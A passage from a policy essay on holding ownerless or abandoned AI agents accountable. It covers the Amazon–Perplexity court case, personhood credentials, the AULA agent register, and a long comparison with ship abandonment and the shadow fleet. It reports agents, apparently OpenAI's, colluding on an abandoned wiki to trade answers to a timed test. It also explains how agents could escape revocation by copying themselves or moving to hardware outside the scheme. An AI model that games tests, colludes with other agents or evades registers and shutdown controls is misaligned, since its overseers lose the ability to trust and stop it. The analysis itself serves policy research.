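According to Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law.

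In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, a customer can't admit an agent that the site has told to stay out.

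The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order while it considered the case and cancelled it on August 4. The hacking law applies to someone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without permission. According to ZwillGen, another law firm, Amazon argued that Perplexity did so because Perplexity's servers sent the assistant instructions for navigating the store. The appeals court disagreed. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court took access to mean entering the computer system itself and held that the law refers to access by people, not software tools. On that reading, the customer accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. The court thought Amazon would probably lose on the Californian law for the same reasons.

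Amazon then asked the full appeals court to reconsider. The court turned down its latest request on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon could still win, because the August ruling concerned only the temporary order and the court sent the case back to the district court.

Amazon lost the injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent at an early stage of one case. The court considered two statutes, and Retail Insight Network reports that it limited its ruling to the facts before it. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers and publishers now face agents that no statute lets them bar. Losing the injunction doesn't oblige Amazon to serve the agent, so Amazon can still try to detect and block it. For now, though, a site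 in Amazon's position can't count on the hacking laws to back up its refusal.

The case is a poor guide to ownerless agents because everyone involved was easy to identify. Perplexity is a well-known company, so Amazon could warn it, sue it and expect it to obey a court order. Amazon also knew who had sent the assistant because the customers had signed in to their own accounts.

The court's reasoning may still matter for abandoned agents. The court held that the customer was the one accessing the store, because the customer had used the assistant to do specific things. Perplexity's assistant could not work without a user's direction. If an agent were still placing orders a year after its owner's death, a court would have to decide whether anyone was accessing the store.

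### Proof that a visitor is a person

If people could prove that they are human, sites would not have to guess which visitors are. In a proof-of-personhood scheme, an issuer such as a government office or a company checks once that an applicant is a real person who has not already enrolled, then puts a credential on their phone. When a site requests proof, the phone confirms that its owner has a valid credential.

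Such a credential can also cover agents. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes that a person vouch for every program that connects to a website. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman that verifies people by scanning their eyes, has launched a narrower tool called AgentKit. According to Gizmodo's *Amid AI Agent Boom, the Tech Industry Makes It Clear*, it is meant to show a shop that a real person is behind an agent making a purchase.

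The main objection to admitting only identified agents is that it would end anonymous use of the web. Today a person can usually read about an illness, look for help to leave a violent partner or criticise a government without proving anything to the site. If every site demanded a credential, issuers and sites might be able to compile a record of what each person did. An issuer could also exclude someone from much of the web by refusing to enrol them.

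Supporters can answer the first concern with cryptography. With a blind signature, for example, the issuer signs a token without seeing the number on it. When the person shows the token to a site, the site can confirm that the issuer signed it, but the site and the issuer can't work out whose it was, even if they compare records. The person can also use a different pseudonym at each site, which stops sites from matching their records.

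That is a good reply to the worry about tracking if the software works as promised, but it does not help people the issuer turns away. Some people have no identity documents or no suitable phone, and others will not let a company scan their eyes. Having many issuers would help. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* points out that many sites already know the person behind a request from their login or purchase history. It describes tokens that these sites could issue. A shop's long-standing customer might then need no further identity check, but somebody who has just come online would have no history.

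Sites could also require identification only for actions that can hurt somebody, such as publishing, sending messages or spending money, and leave reading open to all. This seems the best of the replies, because it would have covered MJ Rathbun's article and would interrupt relatively few visits. According to a report by the security firm Human Security, cited by Gizmodo, only 3% of AI agents' shopping-related activity in 2025 involved checkout or payment.

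Stronger anonymity makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for an agent. If nobody can connect a credential to a name, someone defamed by an agent still can't find its owner. If the issuer can, users have to trust the issuer to resist hackers and governments. Pseudonyms allow a compromise, because a site that bans one keeps the person and their agents from coming back without learning who the person is. The victim would get the agent off that site but would have nobody to sue.

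The main benefit for tethers is a limit on how many agents one operator can run on a site. If each person can have only one credential, an operator who wants to run 1,000 agents on a site that allows one account per person would have to borrow or buy 999 more. Some people would sell theirs, as workers already sell their time to solve CAPTCHAs, but buying credentials would cost money, and a seller might reveal the purchase. The limit does not hinder an operator who wants to release a single agent, because they can use their own credential.

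As with the ID checks at model providers, a credential would reveal that an owner had died only if the owner had to renew it in person. Even then, renewal wouldn't identify owners who had forgotten about their agents, because renewing the credential for their own browsing would also renew it for the agents. To identify them, the site would have to ask owners about each agent separately.

### Rules on paper and sites without a keeper

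A simpler approach is to admit agents without proof of identity and make their owners responsible in the site's terms of service. Moltbook, the social network for agents, had few rules until Meta bought it in 2026. Gizmodo reports that Meta almost immediately introduced full terms of service. Under these terms, agents have no legal standing to use the site themselves, and users are "solely responsible" for their agents, including anything the agents do or fail to do.

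This settles who should answer for an agent, which is useful when the owner is known and still around. A company whose agent defames somebody on Moltbook can't easily claim that the agent acted on its own. But the clause doesn't stop an agent from posting after its owner has died, which leaves a dead person responsible for it. If its operator signed up with a disposable email address, Meta may have nobody to hold to the agreement. The rule would become a tether only if Meta also required owners to confirm regularly that they were still there.

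Meta has staff who could do that, but many websites have none. In September 2026, researchers documented thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers to a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class, though much of this lacks independent confirmation.

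Owners can forget about their websites, just as they can forget about their agents. An abandoned wiki may stay online for years with nobody to install a signature check, read its logs or answer complaints. Its network provider or hosting company, if it has one, could tether the site to its owner by closing it to new posts when the administrator hasn't logged in for a long time. Until companies do this routinely, agents that well-run sites refuse will still be able to post on many abandoned ones.

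## A proposed register that every counterparty checks

Websites, payment companies and server hosts could each demand proof of a responsible owner, but each would have to invent its own test, and an agent that failed one test could try elsewhere. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would give them all the same register to check. Natasha Blycha and six co-authors published it in November 2026 in *Law at the Speed of AI*. It is the fullest proposal so far for combining tethers with chokepoints.

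Most of the authors work for Nooriam, an Australian company that has applied for patents on the design and maintains its technical protocols. Blycha and two others also work for LexChip, which has applied for a patent on hardware that would enforce such rules inside a device. Both companies could profit if governments required registration, as the paper urges, so its claims about the need for AULA deserve some caution. The underlying idea also has academic support. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that law has to provide the means of making and applying rules as well as the rules themselves, and gives registering and identifying autonomous agents as one of three examples.

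Nobody has yet shown that AULA reduces harm. A simulation comparing it with existing controls was still running when the paper appeared.

### One agent's passage through the scheme

The paper includes a sample credential for an agent that may negotiate and buy data licences worth up to A$50,000. On September 11, 2026, the agent presents the credential to a seller for a purchase of A$12,000. Suppose the agent belongs to a market researcher in Sydney who works alone.

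The researcher first registers the agent with an independent registrar and proves their identity, perhaps with Australia's national digital ID. Anyone can look up the agent's public entry, which doesn't name the researcher but shows that an identified person registered the agent and that the registration hasn't been revoked. The registrar keeps the name, discloses it when the law requires, and can refuse to register new agents for anyone whose earlier registrations were revoked. If MJ Rathbun's operator had registered it, Scott Shambaugh could probably have got the operator's name with one court order instead of a chain of subpoenas.

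The researcher then signs a mandate, written partly in ordinary language and partly in code, that sets out what the agent may do. Software called a "legal interlock" compares each proposed action with the mandate before the agent acts. It can allow the action, refuse it, or refer it to a named person. If it lacks the information to decide, it passes the question to the "control plane", a server that holds the agent's current legal status.

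The control plane also issues the agent's credential, which states the spending limit, the purpose and an end date, in this case December 31. The seller runs its own interlock, which checks the signature, the date, the register entry and the size of the purchase. It can do this from stored records without contacting the register. If everything matches, the sale goes through.

The seller's interlock matters more than the researcher's because an operator can move an agent to a machine without an interlock but can't remove the one the seller runs.

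If the researcher withdraws the agent's authority, the control plane notifies the interlocks of the businesses the agent deals with. A seller that misses the notice will keep accepting the credential until it expires. A seller that lost contact with the system on September 11 would accept it for another 111 days, so a credential that expires sooner would be safer.

The mandate can also contain a "call-home clause", which requires the agent to contact the control plane at set intervals and ends the agent's authority if it misses too many calls. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to call five times every 24 hours for instructions on how many cinema tickets to buy, and must buy none if no call is answered.

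### When the researcher dies

Suppose the researcher dies in October. The agent keeps running because a card still pays for its server and its model. On December 31 its credential expires, and from then on the seller refuses it, even if nobody has noticed the death or found the agent.

Blycha and colleagues conclude that an agent detached from its owner loses its authority when its credential expires or it breaches the call-home clause. As with other expiring credentials, this is true only if a person takes part, and the clause as the paper defines it requires only contact with the control plane. In the cinema example, the clause would reveal a missing owner only if a person, rather than another program, gave the instructions.

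AULA could avoid this weakness. The mandate can already refer particular decisions to a named person, so it could refer every renewal too. AULA is also meant to work with other registers, so a record of deaths or dissolved companies could in principle trigger a revocation.

A lapse would also protect the researcher's estate. Under the common law, someone who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound by its dealings with people who don't know the authority has ended. The paper cites an English case from 1879 in which a man had to honour such dealings after his insanity had ended his agent's authority, because the trader had no notice of it. If courts treated AI agents the same way, the estate might have to pay for licences the agent bought in November. But a seller required to check the credential would struggle to argue that it reasonably relied on an expired one.

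### Agents that cannot register

The registrar accepts an agent only if it can link the agent to an identified person or company. Someone who releases an agent to act on its own behalf therefore can't register it, and every business in the scheme will refuse to deal with it. These businesses will also refuse the researcher's agent once its credential lapses.

Revocation doesn't usually stop either agent from running. Each can still write to strangers, publish on a website and deal with anyone who doesn't check the register. Revocation can work as a hardware stop on a robot or other device with a special chip, but someone releasing an agent deliberately is unlikely to choose such a device.

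An ownerless agent can defame someone who has never done business with it, and that person will still want to know whom to sue. The paper therefore goes too far when it argues that the question of who answers for an ownerless agent would not arise if agents had to register before they could transact.

If an agent copies itself, each copy needs its own entry on the register, beneath the original's, and businesses refuse copies that have none. A copy that carries the original's credential may get through until that credential expires or the business learns that it has been revoked. The paper accepts that AULA cannot prevent someone from copying an open-weight model onto hardware outside the scheme.

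A releaser could get an agent onto the register by inventing an owner, as the agent does in the thought experiment about inheritance. They could also register truthfully and then abandon the agent, but its credential would lapse as it does for a neglected agent. A releaser who wanted the agent to last would have to arrange for someone or something to keep renewing the credential.

### How many have to register and how many have to refuse

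Blycha and colleagues acknowledge the main limit, which is that the reduction in harm across an economy is "proportional to the share of the agent population that is registered". They also note that a participant "with means and motive can still operate outside the framework". Secure computing environments and refusals by counterparties make this harder, but an operator can move a software agent to an ordinary machine where none of the technical controls apply. Someone who releases an agent deliberately already has the motive, and a home computer can be enough to run the agent.

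"Proportional" is also a guess until there are simulation results, and parts of the scheme probably wouldn't be proportional. For example, AULA compares the records that two interlocks make of the same deal, so both agents have to be registered. If half of all agents were registered and agents were paired at random, only a quarter of deals would have two records to compare.

For ownerless agents, the share of businesses that refuse unregistered agents matters at least as much as the share of agents that are registered. If owners registered 90% of agents but no business checked, the researcher's agent could go on buying licences after December 31. If owners registered only 10% but every business refused the rest, ownerless agents could buy nothing, though many legitimate agents couldn't either. The paper acknowledges part of this in a footnote, noting that refusals also reduce the harm from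 unregistered agents.

Registration still matters because it determines how much a business loses by refusing an agent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 agents with responsible owners and five with no owner visit a shop. The shop can tell them apart only by checking the register.

| Responsible owners who have registered | Legitimate agents the shop turns away | Legitimate agents turned away for each ownerless one |
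| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 800 | 160 |
| 50% | 500 | 100 |
| 90% | 100 | 20 |
| 99% | 10 | 2 |

Few shops would turn away 800 customers to avoid five agents that pay like any other customer. Owners have little reason to register while few shops refuse unregistered customers. As the paper points out, any organisation can adopt the rule immediately without waiting for others, and each one that does puts pressure on the rest, but the first to adopt it lose the most business.

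The organisations most likely to adopt the register first are those that lose little by refusing unregistered agents. A government department has no competitor that an applicant's agent could go to instead. Banks have an even stronger reason to adopt it, because a bank that refuses every agent today would gain business by admitting registered ones. The paper cites an October 2026 report in *American Banker* that banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts because they have no agreed way to verify an agent or what its customer authorised.

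A company could also apply the rule internally. Its customer database could refuse any agent without a current entry in the company's name, which would shut out a script that a departed analyst left running under a shared key. The company controls both the database and its own agents, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone else to register.

If only some counterparties check the register, its effect depends on what the agent is doing. If a neglected agent places unwanted orders at random shops and 60% of the shops check the register, 60% of the orders fail. But a released agent looking for a server needs only one willing host, and at the same rate of refusal it would usually still find one. A register would therefore protect the businesses that check it long before enough of them did so to deprive an agent of something it needs.

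Governments have taken a few steps towards such a register. The European Union requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register them in a database before putting them on the market, but the database doesn't control what a system does afterwards and probably leaves out most agents. A draft law in Vietnam would give software an electronic identity traceable to its owner. Singapore is exploring whether it could adapt the web's domain-name system to track agents, and whether it needs a national register.

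### Rewards for registering

One way to end the standoff between owners and businesses is to make registration useful to owners before many businesses require it. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a voluntary register with three tiers, modelled on company law.

Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds a description of the agent, including its function, the data it may use and the person or company responsible for it. In exchange, the owner gets some legal protection. For full registration, the owner also posts a surety bond, which can compensate people the agent harms, and adopts a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read. Werbach expects the records to make agents insurable, and insurance to attract more registrations without a government mandate.

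As Blycha and colleagues observe, Werbach's remedies mostly apply after an agent has gone beyond its registered function, while an AULA interlock is meant to block the action beforehand. But if the researcher had posted a bond, it could still compensate a victim after the researcher's death. A company that had guaranteed or insured the agent would also, unlike most of its other suppliers, have a financial reason to check every year whether the researcher was still there.

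Like Zittrain's proposed cap on liability for labelled agents, the rewards would mean very little to a releaser who doesn't expect to be found. But if they persuaded most responsible owners to register, a shop would lose little business by refusing unregistered agents, as the lower rows of the table show. That could make it harder for a released agent to operate, even though the rewards didn't influence its releaser.

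### Identities for agents without owners

Two months before the AULA paper appeared, Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional that shutting out every ownerless agent would be a mistake. Ball expects some of them to do useful, lawful work. If no legitimate business may deal with them, crime will be their main remaining way to pay for computing. Ball compares this with the war on drugs, which made parts of the drug trade worse.

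Ball would instead give every agent a lasting identifier. If an agent acted for a person, its identifier would lead to that person. An ownerless agent would get its own identifier and could trade as long as it obeyed the law. If it committed crimes, businesses would refuse to deal with it and whoever held its assets would freeze them. Ball would still bar ownerless agents from some activities, such as buying houses or operating bulldozers, and would protect people's anonymous speech.

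One clear advantage of this scheme is that it doesn't need the releaser's cooperation. An agent instructed to support itself could apply for an identifier because customers asked for one. The argument is weaker for agents that don't need customers. Somebody who gives an agent $10,000 and tells it to make an enemy miserable has already paid its costs, and the prospect of honest work would not change what it does.

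A blacklist is also useless if a banned agent can come back under a new identity. Ball's model is the American Social Security number, which a person keeps for life, but an agent could copy its memory to another machine and apply as a newcomer. A deposit would make this more expensive. If an agent had to deposit $1,000 for each identifier and would lose the money for breaking the law, a fraud that earned $200 before detection would no longer pay. But an honest agent that cleared $32 a week, as in the earlier example, would need more than seven months to save the deposit.

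Ball also considers attaching the identifier to the model, so that one agent's crimes could get every ownerless agent using the same model blacklisted. Ball offers this partly as a thought experiment and thinks the threshold would have to be much higher than one crime. A model-wide ban would be harder to escape than a ban on one agent, but it would also punish agents that had done nothing wrong. A releaser could also modify an open-weight model until it no longer matched the banned one.

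The disagreement with AULA depends largely on whether exclusion deters people from releasing agents. If it does, giving ownerless agents a lawful place in the economy removes a reason not to release them. Ball thinks such agents are inevitable, in which case exclusion mainly affects how they behave. Exclusion might well discourage somebody who hoped to profit from an agent's lawful business, but it seems unlikely to discourage an artist or a person who believes computation can't be dangerous.

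### Capturing ownerless agents

Fagan proposes giving untraceable agents to whoever first takes control of them, under an old property rule called first possession. If an agent runs on a large cloud company's servers, the new owner would be the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody. The new owner would have a reason to put the agent to good use and would owe tax on its income. They could also enter it in a register like AULA's, since it would now have an identified owner.

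Many agents would earn too little to justify the work of capturing them. Suppose capturing the agent in the earlier example, which makes about $1,660 a year, took $10,000 worth of expert work. If the captor expected it to earn money for only one more year, they would need a bounty of more than $8,340 to make a profit. Fagan suggests that governments or charities could pay such bounties.

Capturing an agent doesn't need the releaser's cooperation either, and unlike a refusal, it can let somebody switch the agent off. But nobody can take the keys out of properly sealed hardware, and a captor who gains control of one copy may leave others running elsewhere.

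The rule could also reward the wrong people. A hacker might break into a privately owned agent and claim that its owner was untraceable. The owner could defeat the claim by coming forward, so the rule would at least give owners a reason to register. Bounties are riskier, because someone could release an agent anonymously, "capture" it and collect the money. To prevent that, the payer would have to identify who had released the agent, which nobody had been able to do.

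### Making the agent itself answerable

Leibo and colleagues think a court could proceed directly against an ownerless agent because they see legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. For example, a society could let an agent sign contracts and make it subject to penalties without letting it vote or deciding whether it is conscious. The agent would need a stable "address", such as a register entry or a cryptographic identifier, so that a court could deal with it even if it had no owner. Blycha and colleagues leave personhood open, but think that AULA could attach duties directly to an agent if the law ever recognised one as a person.

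This would help most with a neglected agent that had built up savings. If it harmed somebody ten years after its owner's death, the victim could sue a defendant with money, even though the owner's estate had already been settled. A poor agent would be a much less useful defendant. At $32 a week, it would take 30 years to pay a $50,000 award.

A releaser could leave the agent with little money, or have it keep its money where no official can freeze it. Personhood might even benefit the releaser if it moved liability from the maker to an agent with no money. The law could avoid this by keeping the maker liable as well, but then the victim would again have to find the maker.

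Leibo and colleagues take their model from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owner is out of reach. This works because a ship must eventually enter a port, where the authorities can hold it. A released agent needs only one computer to run on, which may belong to the person who released it.

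## Ships: registration, abandonment and the shadow fleet

Shipping has had registers, tracking signals and chokepoints for decades, along with owners who abandon or hide their ships. It therefore offers evidence about tethers that isn't yet available from AI agents. The arrest of ships has a close equivalent for agents, as do several other parts of the system.

A merchant ship has to register with one country, its flag state, and the register names an owner. The ship also has a permanent number that stays the same when its name or flag changes, under a scheme run by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency. Its Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder broadcasts its identity and position at short intervals. This signal is a kind of heartbeat, but it doesn't show whether anyone is looking after the ship. Insurers can refuse to cover a ship,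 and ports can detain it or turn it away.

### A guarantee for abandoned crews

A shipowner in financial trouble sometimes stops paying the crew, sending food and fuel, and answering messages. The Maritime Labour Convention, the main treaty on seafarers' working conditions, treats the crew as abandoned if the owner won't pay for their journey home, leaves them without necessary support, or otherwise cuts ties with them, which includes failing to pay wages for two months.

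Most owners who abandon a ship presumably know about it but have run out of money or decided that leaving is cheaper, so they are not much like someone who forgets an agent. An abandoned ship also soon stops for lack of fuel, whereas a neglected agent may keep working. The shipping record therefore can't show whether a tether would stop a neglected agent, but it does show how well an arrangement made in advance works once the owner has gone.

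Since January 18, 2017, the convention has required owners to carry financial security for abandoned crews. Cheng (2020) describes the process in *The effectiveness of the Maritime Labour Convention's financial security certificates*. An insurer, usually one of the mutual associations known as P&I clubs, issues a certificate, and the ship displays a copy where the crew can see it. If the owner stops paying, the crew can contact the insurer directly. The insurer checks the claim, pays up to four months' wages, covers food and medical care, and sends the crew home. It then tries to recover the money from the owner.

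On paper, this is what a neglected agent lacks. Somebody outside the owner's control has agreed in advance to act if the owner doesn't.

### Abandonment since 2017

The figures below come from yearly counts by the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF, 2026), a global federation of unions. The ITF has tracked the number of seafarers only since 2022.

| Year | Abandoned ships | Abandoned seafarers |
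| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 20 | |
| 2017 | 64 | |
| 2018 | 38 | |
| 2019 | 42 | |
| 2020 | 85 | |
| 2021 | 95 | |
| 2022 | 118 | 1,835 |
| 2023 | 132 | 1,983 |
| 2024 | 312 | 4,726 |
| 2025 | 410 | 6,223 |

The ITF puts the world's merchant fleet at about 100,000 ships, so the 2025 count includes around 0.4% of them. Early 2026 looked no better, with 103 further cases in the first quarter, according to the maritime union Nautilus International (2026).

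The rule has helped some crews. In one case described in IMO's *Seafarer abandonment*, an insurer paid four months' wages to the crew of the Miss Gaunt, a ship abandoned in India, and all of them were home by the end of March 2019. This took continuous pressure from two UN agencies. West P&I, one of the insurers, says that abandoned crews now get home quickly in many countries, and blames failures elsewhere on governments that ignore their duties under the convention.

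Insurers can also delay help to abandoned crews. The ITF describes four Indian seafarers who had been on the Eleen Armonia, off Nigeria, without pay since June 2025. The ship's insurer contacted them in December and offered to help, but then said it was waiting for permission from the company, which had not replied for a week. The main advantage of an independent insurer is that it can act when the owner is missing, and it loses that advantage if it waits for the owner's permission.

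The guarantee also provides only four months' cover for wages. Unpaid wages count as abandonment after two months, by which time a crew has used up half the cover, and many crews wait longer out of loyalty or fear. Cheng cites a Singapore case from 2016, before the rule took effect, in which 23 of 42 claimants were owed more than four months' wages. Across all the 2025 cases, owners owed seafarers $25.8 million, of which the ITF had recovered $16.5 million.

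According to Nautilus International, ships lacked the required guarantee in 185 (45%) of the 409 abandonment cases that the joint database of the IMO and the International Labour Organization (ILO) recorded for 2025. The share was almost the same in 2023, at 62 of 142 cases, according to the IMO. Cases on ships with a guarantee also rose, from 80 to 224, so ships without one can't explain the whole increase.

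The Mister Yunis, whose 11 crew members were abandoned in Tuzla, Türkiye, in June 2025, may be one of these uninsured cases. Abandoned Seafarers' entry on the ship, *Mister Yunis abandoned in Tuzla, Türkiye (2025)*, lists no insurance dates. The crew didn't get home until the following March, and the ITF paid for the Indian members' journey. The ITF says they left without their wages, but the captain wrote that everyone had been paid in full.

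The guarantee was meant to help crews after an owner leaves. It does little to make the owner stay, and it doesn't take the ship away from them. Cheng warned that an owner who kept paying the insurance premiums could send one crew home and then fail to pay the next. The 2025 figures are consistent with this, since the 409 cases involved only 364 ships.

### Better reporting or more abandonment

The number of reported cases rose sharply in the year the rule took effect, but better reporting is a more likely cause than the rule. Late in 2016, people in the industry and the press complained that many cases were missing from the IMO and ILO database, and the agencies began working with the ITF and shipowners to fill the gaps. Comparing the years before and after 2017 therefore shows very little about whether the rule worked.

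Reporting has probably continued to improve. *Abandoned at Sea and Stranded in Port*, by Simic, Hess and colleagues, found that the ITF had reported 94% of the 854 cases in the database from 2019 to 2024. The count therefore depends heavily on how many ships the ITF's inspectors can visit and how many seafarers know to call them. Inspectors regained easy access to ships when pandemic restrictions ended in 2023, just before the largest increase. In Lloyd's List's *Seafarer abandonment cases spike in 2024* (2025), an ITF official said that better reporting systems had led many more seafarers to get in touch.

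Some of the rise may still be real. NDTV lists wars, pandemic disruption and sharp swings in freight costs as reasons operators have abandoned their ships. It also mentions the shadow fleet, the tankers that carry sanctioned oil. Lloyd's List's *Two thirds of tanker abandonments involve shadow fleet vessels* (2026) reports that 27 of the 46 cases on larger oil and gas tankers in 2025 involved shadow ships. Those 27 cases are a high share of tanker cases but a small part of the total, which grew by 278 between 2023 and 2025.

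My best guess is a mixture of the two, but the data can't separate them or show how many owners would have abandoned their crews without the rule.

Flag states reported only about 3% of the abandonment cases Simic and colleagues studied, and port states reported none, even though both have duties towards abandoned crews. Nearly all the reports came from a union that hears directly from hungry, unpaid crew members. A neglected AI agent has no crew to report it, which is a good reason to prefer a tether that lapses unless a person renews it over one that depends on somebody making a claim.

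### Registers that compete for owners

A flag of convenience is the flag of a country other than the owner's, often chosen for its low fees and light rules. The ITF found that 82% of the ships abandoned in 2025 flew one, compared with about 30% of the world fleet. The ITF is bound to find more abandonment among these ships because it has campaigned against such flags since 1948 and carried out more than 9,000 inspections of ships flying them in 2025, but the gap is still large.

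Simic and colleagues explain how competition between registers can produce this result. Small registers that want more fees accept old ships with doubtful ownership, and some withdraw their flag when an owner abandons a crew, which lets them avoid the cost of helping. LISCR (2026), the company that runs Liberia's register, reports that the IMO's Legal Committee discussed this practice in April. The committee thought that removing a ship from the register doesn't end the flag state's existing duties, but enforcing those duties is difficult.

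A register of agents could have the same problem. If several registrars competed for fees, owners who wanted to avoid scrutiny would choose the one that asked the fewest questions. Revoking a harmful agent's registration could also hurt the people it is meant to protect, if the registrar then no longer had to keep the owner's name or help the agent's victims. The rules would need to require registrars to keep doing both after revocation.

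Port inspections partly make up for careless ship registers. They have become the main way to enforce international standards because many flag states do so little. The countries in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, a regional inspection agreement, also put flag states on white, grey and black lists based on how their ships perform. Businesses that deal with AI agents could grade registrars similarly and refuse agents from the worst ones.

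No binding international framework governs ship registration, according to The Maritime Executive (2026). In April 2026 the IMO's Legal Committee approved voluntary guidelines under which registers should check who really owns a ship, whether its IMO number is genuine, whether it is insured and whether its previous register has removed it. The Nautical Institute's *Legal Issues at the IMO* (2026) reports a dispute over whether registers should also check national sanctions lists or only the UN's. Governments would probably have the same argument about which AI agents an international register should exclude.

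### How the shadow fleet hides

The shadow fleet consists of tankers that move sanctioned oil without using Western shipping, insurance or finance. Similar networks had long served Iran and Venezuela. According to FleetLeaks' *Russia's 'Shadow Fleet' Grows to 600 Vessels, EU Reports* (2026), the Russian part dates from December 2022, when the European Union banned most imports of Russian crude by sea and joined the G7 countries in capping its price for buyers elsewhere. Western companies could no longer ship, insure or finance Russian oil sold above the cap. Buyers in India and China could still take it, so anyone who could deliver it without Western services could make money.

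Estimates of the shadow fleet's size differ because the term has no legal definition. The FleetLeaks article puts Russia's shadow fleet at about 600 ships. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) gives about 1,000 worldwide, and Sea and Job reports industry estimates of 1,200 to 1,600, or around a fifth of all tankers.

Evaders find ways around each part of the tether. They can get around the register by flying a false flag, which means claiming a ship is registered in a country that has never registered it. The IMO had identified 529 such ships by April 2026 and 587 by December 2, according to Schuler (2026), in *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*. Not all of them carry oil. Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting* adds that 356 of the 529 had no classification society, an organisation that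 checks whether a ship is sound.

The AIS transponder is no harder to defeat. A crew can switch it off or make it broadcast a false position, and some ships run two AIS systems. Others use the IMO number of a ship sent for scrap. VesselTracker (2025) counted 46 such cases in October and November 2025, up from 19 in the same months of 2024.

Hidden ownership can leave victims with nobody to pursue. The tanker Caroline Bezengi, for example, ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman with 800,000 barrels of Russian crude on board, and the clean-up may cost $200 million to $500 million. According to *Shadow Tankers Rise*, the company registered as its owner had already dissolved, its flag state had suspended the register for fraud, and no insurer has come forward. Oman is about as badly off as it would be if the owner had forgotten the ship.

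### Sanctions, seizures and a willing flag

Sanctioning individual ships has not taken most of them out of service. VesselTracker reports that 80% of the ships sanctioned in 2025 had changed flag by that December, after 64 days on average, down from 267 days in 2018. In September 2026, sanctioned shadow tankers carried 67% of Russia's seaborne crude, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026). Sanctions may still have made each voyage more expensive.

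Seizures had a clearer effect. A warship may board a ship at sea if it has good reason to think the ship has no nationality, so a false flag gives a navy grounds to act. Governments had detained at least 23 falsely flagged ships since December 2024, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Flagged Fleet Expands Amid Sanctions* (2026). The British navy seized another suspect ship, the Smyrtos, in the English Channel in June 2026. In early September, the tracking company Windward found that no falsely flagged tanker had loaded Russian oil for two months, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026).

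Many of the ships switched to a flag state that would accept them. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air counted 107 tankers that had joined Russia's register since January 2025, as reported in The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched* (2026). Another 86 ships joined between July and early October 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026). Russian warships have begun to escort tankers past the European states that inspect and board them.

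The register now works better in the narrow sense that these ships fly a real flag and everyone knows which state is responsible for them. But that state wants the oil delivered, and identifying the responsible party stops a ship only if that party is willing to stop it or somebody else can force that party to. The same would be true of an agent owned by a government, or by a company that a government protected.

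The effects of port bans and insurance checks are harder to measure because governments often aim several measures at the same ships, but the evidence on insurance is discouraging. LISCR reports that the Legal Committee's April meeting discussed a sunken ship whose insurance proved unenforceable, and heard that some registers lack the capacity to check insurers properly. The ITF lists the insurer as unknown for 192 of the 410 ships abandoned in 2025. If a register of agents required bonds or insurance, as Werbach proposes for its top tier, somebody would have to check that the insurer could pay.

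Exclusion can also keep a worn-out ship from being retired. RUSI's *From Sanctions to the Scrapyard* describes how banks refuse to handle payments for sanctioned tankers even when the buyer wants to scrap them, although S&P Global found that shadow operators scrapped 20 tankers over ten months. A company that cuts off an agent should similarly leave a way for someone to shut it down properly, for instance by letting a liquidator use the agent's frozen money to refund customers.

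### A hull and a copy

Enforcement at sea depends heavily on the ship being a valuable physical object. Tankers from Russia's Baltic ports have to pass through the Danish straits, and many continue through the English Channel, where a navy can find and board them. An owner whose ship is seized also loses a lot of money; S&P Global cites an estimate of $59 million for a 15-year-old supertanker. An inspector can go aboard and examine the hull, whatever name, flag or number the ship uses.

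An agent that can copy itself can avoid all of this. It doesn't have to pass through a strait, and its copies can run in several countries at once. Seizing one copy might cost the operator a few weeks' server rent. No inspector could tell the original from a copy by looking at it. A copy could start work under a new name within minutes, while a sanctioned tanker takes about two months to change its flag.

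But the shadow fleet has resources that very few agents will have. At an illustrative price of $50 a barrel, the Caroline Bezengi's cargo would have been worth $40 million, enough to pay a register, an insurer and a crew to take risks. The hypothetical agent that clears $32 a week could pay little to anyone who broke the rules for it. A dishonest supplier might still profit by serving thousands of agents automatically, as resellers of model access already do with their customers.

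A tanker also needs more people to cooperate than an AI agent does. It needs a crew, a port at each end and a buyer for its cargo. Evaders have found all of these, partly because some large countries never agreed to refuse them. An agent may need only a server and a way to pay for it. If refusing service could not keep tankers out of business, it is unlikely to work better against agents that can move between hosts and copy themselves. It has a better chance against the single-machine agents that people could release today.
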